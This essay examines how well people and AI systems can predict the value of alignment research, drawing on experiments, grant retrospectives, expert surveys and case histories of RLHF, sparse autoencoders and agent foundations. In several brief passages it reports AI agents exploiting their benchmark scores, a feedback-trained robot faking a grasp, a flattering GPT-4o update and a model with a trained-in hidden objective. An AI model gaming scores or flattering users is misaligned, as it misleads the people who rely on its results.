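Experience with similar experiments can make predictions much more accurate. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) assembled 2,653 real experiments on nine AI systems. They tested how well Claude Opus 5 could rank untried changes by measuring the correlation between its predicted order and the actual order. Across five of the systems, the correlation averaged 0.51 when the model relied on general knowledge and 0.77 when it could read the results of earlier experiments on the same system. They also compared 13 language models on one system, and the weakest model with access to earlier results did better than the strongest without it.

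Records from other systems helped less, raising the average from 0.63 to 0.73 in a separate test where all the systems were small language models in training. They can also be misleading. Variants of Muon, a method of updating a network's weights, had mostly helped other systems, so a simple statistical method that looked for similar past experiments predicted that one variant would improve a system called Nanochat. But Nanochat already used Muon, and the variant made it worse. Claude predicted the decline almost exactly from general knowledge.

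A forecaster can also try an idea on a small scale. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) studied an AI agent that wrote 15 candidate programs at each step but ran only one. The agent had 24 hours on each of 20 tasks, and a score of 1 equalled the best published result.

- Choosing candidates at random gave an average score of 0.684.
- Choosing by reading the candidates and the results of earlier ones gave 0.711.
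- Choosing after small pilot experiments gave 0.729.
- Running every candidate and keeping the best at each step would have given 0.748, ignoring the cost of the extra runs.

Reading alone achieved about 40% of the possible improvement, and pilots raised this to 70%. The pilots took part of the 24 hours, so the agent was behind the others at first and overtook them later.

### When running every idea is cheap

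Researchers can skip most of the predicting if experiments take little enough time and compute. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built AI agents from Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, including deception and giving in to users' mistaken beliefs. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They repeatedly proposed a training method, spent about half an hour training a model with it, and received a score from several benchmarks.

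Chen and colleagues also paid 28 researchers with experience in AI safety to propose methods, and gave each up to eight hours. On all seven problems for which people submitted ideas, the agents beat the best human method, after an average of 6.4 hours. The people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, so this isn't a fair comparison of human and AI judgement. As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, the agents' score is also biased upwards because it is the highest of about 150 noisy measurements. But the best methods also worked on benchmarks the agents had never seen, so noise can't explain all of the improvement.

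In an experiment more relevant to early selection, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well. When an agent can test a hundred methods and drop the ones that fail, the quality of the first idea matters much less. Wen, Qiu and colleagues also report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that AI agents outperformed human researchers at training a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one, a problem with a clear score.

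When methods are cheap to test, researchers can therefore skip much of the early selection among them, but someone still has to choose the problem and how to score it. Agents that worked on a single benchmark didn't find methods that helped on others. Chen and colleagues also caught agents exploiting the scoring in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, which deliberately takes advantage of the optimizer's curse.

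The approach also depends on short experiments. If training had taken a month per method instead of half an hour, five agents working in parallel would have needed two and a half years to test all 150 methods. Chen and colleagues expect some alignment failures to appear only when AI systems work on their own for days. For those cases, they recommend training models to forecast which methods will work, so choosing methods in advance becomes important again when experiments are slow.

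### From an experiment to an agenda

An agenda's value depends on many results over several years, and on whether they still matter for later AI systems. Suppose a judge's predictions of early experiments have a correlation of 0.7 with the results, as Opus 5.5's did. If the results have a correlation of 0.3 with the agendas' eventual value, and the predictions contain no other information about that value, the predictions' correlation with it is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. The 0.3 is a made-up figure, because nobody has measured the actual correlation. Unless the actual correlation is high, even perfect predictions of early experiments would be a poor guide to an agenda's value.

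High estimates of an agenda's value also need to be shrunk, because predictions about agendas are imperfect too. The figures for Opus 5.5 suggest cutting benchmark estimates by a fifth, but a funder has no reason to think that would be nearly enough for agendas. The models' success at predicting whether a change will help or hurt is also hard to apply. A benchmark shows whether a change helped, but researchers may disagree for years about whether an agenda has made AI safer or sped up the development of dangerous systems.

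Training forecasters on past results would be difficult because it is hard to tell which agendas succeeded. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that alignment research includes important tasks that are hard to supervise, so its results could look compelling but contain critical errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. A model trained on agendas that seemed to succeed would learn to predict apparent success rather than actual success.

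A small number of past results can improve predictions if they come from similar experiments. In one of the tests by Wang and colleagues, the results of 34 earlier experiments raised the correlation between predicted and actual rankings from 0.48 to 0.62. But all 34 experiments tested changes to the same system and used the same benchmark. Alignment agendas start from different ideas about what the problem is and have no common score, so a forecaster would learn much less from a few dozen finished agendas.

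## What the record of alignment agendas shows about early selection

A forecaster can't learn from a few dozen finished alignment agendas without knowing how well each one turned out. Nobody knows this, because people can't observe a catastrophe that never happened, and opinions of an agenda can change completely within a few years.

Ruby (2024), in *How do we know that "good research" is good?*, describes two ways of recognising good research. The better one is to use the research and see that it works. The other, "eigen-evaluation", relies on the approval of good researchers, who count as good because other good researchers approve of them. Ruby thinks only eigen-evaluation is available for work on aligning superintelligent AI.

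A small example shows what can go wrong. Suppose a field has two schools, and each person's approval counts in proportion to their own standing. Members of school A give 90% of their approval to one another, while members of school B give 80% to one another and 20% to A. If a is A's share of the field's total standing, it settles where

a = 0.9a + 0.2(1 − a)

which gives a = 2/3. School A ends up with twice the standing of school B because B's members are more generous to their rivals, and this would be so even if B were right.

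### Stand-ins for success

Adoption by AI developers is the easiest sign of success to observe. Developers adopt methods that improve their products, so this measure favours agendas with commercial uses over those designed for systems that don't exist yet. A widely used method may also do little about the risks its inventors meant to address.

Researchers' later judgements can take those risks into account. But the researchers know which agendas became popular, and many have spent years on one of them. It is also hard to say what they should judge. In *An experiment to evaluate the value of one researcher's work*, Nuño Sempere (2020) scored projects on criteria including upvotes, benefits to the researcher's career and whether the work cleared up the researcher's own confusion. He later found that parts of his scheme didn't suit research, because it was hard to say whether a theoretical project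 was tractable.

When researchers abandon their own agenda, their judgment against it is more believable because it goes against their interests. But researchers also leave because money runs out, a better idea comes along, or they think there is too little time. Counting abandonments as failures also penalises candour, since an agenda whose researchers never admit defeat will appear more successful than one whose researchers test it honestly and stop.

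### Putting numbers on past work

Sempere, who works at the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, has also asked groups of people to value past work. For *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* (2022), he recruited six researchers from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do as much good as possible. Each spent an hour or two using an app to compare 15 works in pairs, estimating how many times as valuable one was as the other. The works ranged from a forum comment to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory.

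The judges ranked the works similarly but disagreed about how much their values differed. One judge rated the most valuable work about 126,000 (10^5.1) times as valuable as the least valuable, while another put the ratio at about 4 trillion (10^12.6).

That disagreement affects how far a funder should concentrate her money. Suppose each work is worth the same fraction of the one ranked above it, and the whole list spans R powers of ten. The best of the 15 works then holds a share of roughly

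1 − 10^(−R/14)

of the total value. This is 57% for the judge with the narrowest range and 87% for the one with the widest. The work in the middle of the list would be worth 1/355 of the best work to the first judge and about one two-millionth to the second. Two people can therefore agree completely about which work is better and still disagree about whether the middle of the list deserves any money.

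The judges also contradicted themselves. One valued work M at twice as much as L, L at 100 times as much as K, and K at twice as much as J. These ratios imply that M is worth 400 times as much as J, but when he compared the two directly, he put the ratio at 33. For another judge, one chain of comparisons between two works gave a ratio of 10 and another gave 50,000. A commenter said that they had little intuition for such values without long thought, because most of a work's impact depends on whether a few very specific consequences follow.

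Most of those works weren't about alignment. Sempere's *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants* (2022) covered nine grants that were all meant to reduce risks from AI. He asked six people whose judgement he trusted how much each grant had achieved compared with a world in which Open Philanthropy hadn't made it. Each person spent two to three hours on the task.

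1. They compared grants in pairs with the same app.
2. They placed the grants in a tree, comparing each with a reference grant and the reference grants with a year of work by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano.
3. They looked at both results and gave a best guess.
4. They discussed the grants for an hour and estimated again.

One judge skipped the tree and another read notes instead of joining the discussion. For the five judges who used both methods, Sempere compared the two 90% confidence intervals for each grant and found that they did not overlap in 19 of 45 cases. If the intervals had correctly described independent errors of equal size, only about 2% of pairs would have failed to overlap, so the judges were far less certain of their own opinions than they believed.

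Several judges gave most of the value to a single grant and almost none to several others. One assigned 71% of the total to a $429,770 grant for Oxford research on the global politics of AI, which was roughly a tenth of the money. But the judge made this estimate about four years later, and the grant funded policy research, not a technical agenda.

After the discussion, the judges' 90% intervals for the Oxford grant all overlapped. Sempere says the final estimates mostly agreed and treats this as weak evidence that they were accurate. Overlap was easy to achieve, since one interval ran from 0.1 to 1,000. The grant reviewers in Pier's experiments also agreed more after discussion, but only within their own panels. Sempere suggests asking a separate group to value the same grants, which would show whether his judges had become more accurate or had only come to agree with one another.

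He also tried estimating the Oxford group's value directly. He assumed a 12% chance that someone would build AGI before 2030, a 30% chance that it would then happen in Britain, a 90% chance that DeepMind would be the builder in that case, and an increase from 50% to 55% in the chance of a good outcome. Multiplying these figures gives a 0.16 percentage point reduction in existential risk, though Sempere reports 0.081. When he replaced the figures with ranges, the estimate rose to 0.52. Even someone who knows what a grant's recipients went on to do can easily misjudge its value several-fold.

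### What became of 23 small grants

Sempere had earlier tried to answer a simpler question. The Long-Term Future Fund makes grants for work on humanity's long-term prospects, much of it related to AI. The fund's *April 2019* (2019) reports that the managers chose 21 grantees by a mixture of independent voting and discussion. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021) searched the internet for the results of that round and the previous one, leaving out five grants because of possible conflicts of interest.

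| Outcome | Grants | Share of money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | 22% |
| As successful as expected | 5 | 18% |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | 10% |
| Not successful | 3 | 13% |
| Very little information | 6 | 36% |

Sempere gives the success rate as 30% to 40%. In the table, successes make up 48% of grants and about 40% of the money if the six grants with little information count as failures. Some of those six probably weren't failures, because he found that several grantees had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. If all six had succeeded, the success rate would be 74% of grants.

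Six grants did better than expected and six did worse, which shows no clear sign of the disappointment that the optimizer's curse would produce. But the six unknown cases could easily change that, and Sempere decided what to expect of each grant after its results were available. He also judged grants against their own aims. Robert Miles, who received $39,000 to make videos about alignment, raised his average audience from about 20,000 views to 107,000. Sempere rated this grant more successful than expected, but points out that nobody knows whether the videos produced any researchers.

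In Sempere's retrospective, grantees who had already done the kind of work they proposed seemed to do much better than the others. This agrees with the evidence that past work predicts scientists' later citations, but selecting on that basis would have favoured established people over founders of new agendas. The retrospective also has no verdicts on the applications that the fund rejected, so its figures can't show whether the fund's managers chose better than chance.

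### How far researchers' rankings agree

Researchers' current rankings can show whether there is a common opinion to test, even if value is hard to measure afterwards. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of AI reliability and security, and 53 responded. For each area they knew well, the experts rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that solving its main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI (importance), and that another $10 million over two years would produce significant, measurable progress (tractability). O'Brien and colleagues multiplied each area's two average ratings to get its promise score.

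| Area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence and task-specific scaling patterns | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Evaluations of deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Oversight and monitoring of language-model agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
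| Evaluations of cyber capabilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

The top-ranked area, forecasting what larger models will be able to do, received its perfect score for importance from just three people. The experts gave 546 assessments, or about five per area. If individual ratings of an area have a standard deviation of 1, which is a guess, the average of five has a standard error of 0.45. Among 100 equally important areas, the highest average would then be about 1.1 points above the true value, so chance alone could put an ordinary area near the top.

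Different people also rated different areas. O'Brien and colleagues mainly invited people who had written important papers in each area, so many of the experts were probably rating their own subject. An area could score higher because its researchers are more enthusiastic. In addition, a scale from 1 to 5 can't register a large difference in value. The highest score for promise is only 2.4 times the score of an area rated neutral on both questions. The survey is therefore not evidence for or against predicted skew.

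The rankings depend heavily on the criterion. Eight areas, including attempts to understand models' reasoning and extract their hidden knowledge, scored high on importance but not on how much progress $10 million could bring within two years. The security company Irregular also published separate rankings for importance and cost-effectiveness. Its *Introducing AI Security Priorities* reports that the most cost-effective priorities are shared tools and procedures, while many of the most important are among the hardest to carry out.

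Opinions about the future also affect how people rank priorities. In February 2026, before a summit on existential risk, 59 leading people in the field said whether various risks should get more or fewer resources. Those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more on preventing AI takeover, while those who expected it later leaned towards spending less. When asked to choose up to three kinds of work that needed much more money and staff, only 15% of respondents included technical safety research. The question was about additional resources, so the other 85% may still have valued the technical work already under way.

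### Scores published in 2020

A ranking is more useful as a test if it is old enough for some of its predictions to be checked. Andrew Critch wrote *Some AI Research Areas and Their Relevance to Existential Safety* (2020) after spending two years writing a longer report on the subject. It gives each of ten research areas a score out of 10 for how much the area helps to prevent AI from causing a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. It also scores how neglected each area was in 2015 and 2020 and forecasts how neglected it would be in 2030.

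| Area | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2020 | Forecast neglect in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness to unfamiliar conditions | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Agent foundations | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Training several AI agents together | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Preference learning | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Minimising side effects | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Human–robot interaction | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Fairness | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Computational social choice | 7 | 5 | 4 |
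| Accountability | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Critch gave preference learning, the field that includes learning from human feedback, a low score because of his theory of how research helps. He thought that helping a single user control a single AI system would mostly bring products to market sooner, leaving society less time to agree on rules. He thought research would help more by showing in advance that companies could meet demands governments might later make, such as fairness or accountability. Governments have since regulated AI more, notably through the European Union's AI Act of 2024. That supports his forecast that demand would rise, but not his claim that research in these areas would make extinction less likely.

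Many alignment researchers would reject the theory because, if AI systems might pursue aims that nobody wants, helping developers control those aims reduces the danger directly. Events since 2020 don't settle this argument, because both sides expected companies to deploy more capable systems and they disagree about which dangers matter most. The helpfulness scores are the hardest to check, although funders would most like to check them.

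The neglect scores are closer to ordinary forecasts, but they are less informative than they look. Critch predicted that all ten areas would become less neglected, as he thought they all had since 2015. Anyone who expected AI research to keep growing would have predicted the same. His ranking of the areas also changes little, with a correlation of 0.84 between the scores for 2020 and 2030. His most distinctive forecasts were the large falls in neglect for interpretability and for training several agents together.

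Interpretability has grown much as Critch predicted. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have substantial teams, and many smaller groups work on it. But there is no agreed measure of neglect. Critch gave human–robot interaction different scores depending on whether the reader wanted to join a small field or one he thought most AI researchers should join. Even if someone accurately predicts where researchers will go, they still haven't predicted which agenda will be most valuable.

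### Learning from human feedback

In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. People watched pairs of short clips of an AI system's behaviour and chose the better one. A separate reward model learned to predict those choices, and training then adjusted the system to score well with it. After about 900 comparisons, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, which would be hard to specify in code. The team hoped the method would eventually let powerful systems serve complicated human values instead of goals simple enough to write down.

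Few alignment agendas have been adopted as widely as training on human feedback. In 2022, OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. Later that year, OpenAI used the method to train ChatGPT. Human feedback and its later variants, some of which use AI systems as judges, have since become a standard part of training chatbots.

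Critch predicted some of this in 2020, when he wrote that preference learning was "going to take off" and that he expected companies to use it to make products people would want. He had some early evidence, because OpenAI had published a successful application to summarising text two months before. His neglect score for preference learning had already fallen to 1, so his forecast that it would reach 0 added little.

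It was apparent from the beginning that training on human feedback can reward behavior that only looks right to the judges. OpenAI's 2017 announcement described a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but instead moved between the object and the camera, so that it only seemed to hold it. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had become too eager to flatter and agree with users, and blamed the way it had used feedback, including users' ratings of answers. The early researchers had anticipated the general problem, but not how large the market for imperfect systems would be.

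Whether the agenda made the world safer is still disputed. Its defenders say that it taught models to follow instructions and gave researchers a basic method to improve on. Critics say that it made language models profitable and intensified the race to improve them. Christiano defended the work in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), arguing that others would soon have developed the method anyway. If so, the agenda did less good and less harm than its fame suggests. Even someone who in 2017 had perfectly predicted its adoption would not have known whether to fund it.

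### Sparse autoencoders

Interpretability researchers have long struggled with the fact that a single unit in a network often responds to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small extra network that tries to separate them. If x is the list of numbers that describes a model's activity at some point, the SAE computes

f = ReLU(Wx + b), x̂ = Vf + c

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and W, V, b and c are learned. The list f is much longer than x, and each entry is called a feature. In the basic version, training makes

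‖x − x̂‖² + λΣfᵢ

as small as possible. The first term rewards the SAE for reconstructing the model's activity accurately, and the second for using few features at a time. Researchers hoped that each feature would then stand for a single understandable concept.

Early results were encouraging. In October 2023, Anthropic used the method to extract thousands of mostly understandable features from a very small language model, and said that the main remaining obstacle to interpreting large models was engineering rather than science. In May 2024, it extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers turned that feature up, the bridge came up constantly in the model's responses. That summer, Google DeepMind released more than 400 trained SAEs for other researchers to use.

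In March 2025, Google DeepMind's team published negative results from a test of whether SAEs helped to detect harmful intent in users' requests. A simple classifier that used the model's raw activity did almost perfectly, even on kinds of requests missing from its training data. Classifiers that used a few SAE features did clearly worse on those unfamiliar requests. The team made SAEs a lower priority, although it still thought them useful for some purposes, such as exploring what a model or dataset contains.

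Arb Research lists that post among DeepMind's outputs for 2025, along with *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, in which Neel Nanda and colleagues argue for choosing methods by how well they perform on concrete tasks. But Anthropic kept working on the agenda, and in 2025 it used a related kind of network to trace the steps a model takes to reach an answer. In another Anthropic experiment, three of four teams discovered a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model, and SAEs were among the tools the teams could use. Because one leading group still supported the agenda at the end of 2025, even though another had stopped, it is too early to call it a failure.

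The clearest dated forecasts came from Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT. On 5 May 2024, he published ten predictions about what Anthropic's next SAE paper would do, with a probability for each. The paper appeared on 21 May, and he graded his predictions the same day in *EIS XIII*. By his account, of the ten things he listed, the paper did only the three he had thought more likely than not, mainly demonstrations that features were understandable and could change a model's behaviour. The other seven included more demanding tests, such as removing a harmful behaviour as effectively as existing methods could.

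Casper also scored the paper against his expectations. It gained 1 − p points for each thing it did and lost p points for each thing it didn't do, where p was his probability. Adding these up gives

score = number of predictions that came true − sum of the probabilities

He reported a score of −0.74. Three predictions came true, so his probabilities must have added up to 3.74. He had therefore expected slightly more from the paper than it delivered, though a difference of that size on ten predictions could easily be due to chance.

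These forecasts were good, but they covered one paper and were made about two weeks ahead. A paper may leave out a test because its authors were interested in something else, so its contents are only indirect evidence of what SAEs can do. Still, Casper had doubted that SAEs would soon beat simpler methods at practical tasks, and DeepMind's results ten months later supported his doubt. He also acknowledged that some of his earlier predictions about interpretability had been wrong.

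Critch's score of 8 for interpretability would not have helped a funder in 2020 choose among approaches within the area, since work on SAEs in language models began about three years later. When SAEs did appear, the people with the most information invested in them, and DeepMind's team changed its mind only after running the tests itself.

### Agent foundations at MIRI

MIRI set out its agent foundations agenda in 2014. Soares and his colleague Benja Fallenstein argued that nobody understood how an ideal agent should reason about itself, other agents or mathematical facts it hasn't yet proved, and that these gaps would make highly capable AI hard to trust. The agenda's best-known result is *Logical Induction* (2016), which describes a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements and improve those probabilities over time. The method would take far too much computation to use in practice.

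Open Philanthropy, a large funder, recorded its opinion of MIRI's research at the time. In 2016 it gave MIRI $500,000 despite "strong reservations" about the research. In 2017, after a machine learning researcher praised *Logical Induction* highly, it awarded another $3.75 million over three years. It said its advisers' opinions still left it sceptical on balance, but the case that the work might turn out to be extremely valuable was now stronger. Because this was a hits-based grant, a disappointing result doesn't prove that it was a mistake.

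In January 2024, MIRI announced that it would concentrate on policy and public communication because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. Its agent foundations researchers left later that year to work independently. MIRI's leaders said they had become less optimistic that agent foundations would produce breakthroughs soon enough, given how quickly AI was advancing. AI developers don't use its results to train their systems, though a few researchers continue the work.

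DeepMind gave SAEs lower priority because they did worse than a simpler method. MIRI gave agent foundations lower priority because it thought there was too little time, so the theory could still be correct, and valuable in a world where AI develops slowly. Someone who gave up on agent foundations in 2016 because they expected advanced AI within 15 years, and someone who thought the mathematics was irrelevant, would both seem to have been right by 2024, though only the second was judging the agenda itself.

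Open Philanthropy's reservations are the best early warning on record, but it still funded the work. Critch gave the agenda 3 out of 10 for helpfulness. He gave it 8 for educational value, the highest on his list, because it involves questioning assumptions that other researchers take for granted. He estimated that about half of the world's progress in the area happened at MIRI, and he didn't expect universities to do much more. This concentration made the agenda vulnerable to a decision by one organisation, though he didn't predict that MIRI would leave. The agenda's main benefit may have been to improve how researchers think about other problems, but nobody has measured that effect.

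### Choosing the prophets afterwards

Many people have published opinions about alignment, and some would have been right by luck, so a good record on past agendas is not enough reason to follow someone's advice on the next one. If 200 people had each guessed whether three agendas would meet their founders' hopes, with an even chance of being right each time, about 25 would have been right about all three. Someone who looked only for people who had been right would find those 25 and miss the other 175, and the 25 would do no better than anyone else on their next guess.

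General pessimists also have an advantage, because if nine out of ten ambitious agendas disappoint, someone who dismisses them all will be right 90% of the time. But that record wouldn't help anyone find the tenth, which may be worth more than the other nine combined. Forecasters should therefore get credit for distinguishing the agendas that will succeed from those that won't, not just for expecting failure.

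Memories of past foresight are weaker evidence than dated forecasts. Critch recalls deciding in 2011 that deep learning would probably take off and create a need for alignment research, and he uses this to support his worry about what would follow in the 2020s. He may well have been right, but readers of his post can't see what else he believed in 2011, or how many others felt as strongly about technologies that failed. His scores for 2020 are better evidence because they cover ten areas, including those where he may prove wrong.

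A fairer test would use a complete set of forecasts from one date and score them all by rules fixed beforehand. O'Brien and colleagues have collected something close to this, experts' judgments from early 2025 about where $10 million would produce measurable progress within two years. Someone could check those judgments in 2027, but only for areas that received the money, and only after deciding what counts as significant progress. To learn about the other areas, a funder would have to fund some that the experts rated poorly.
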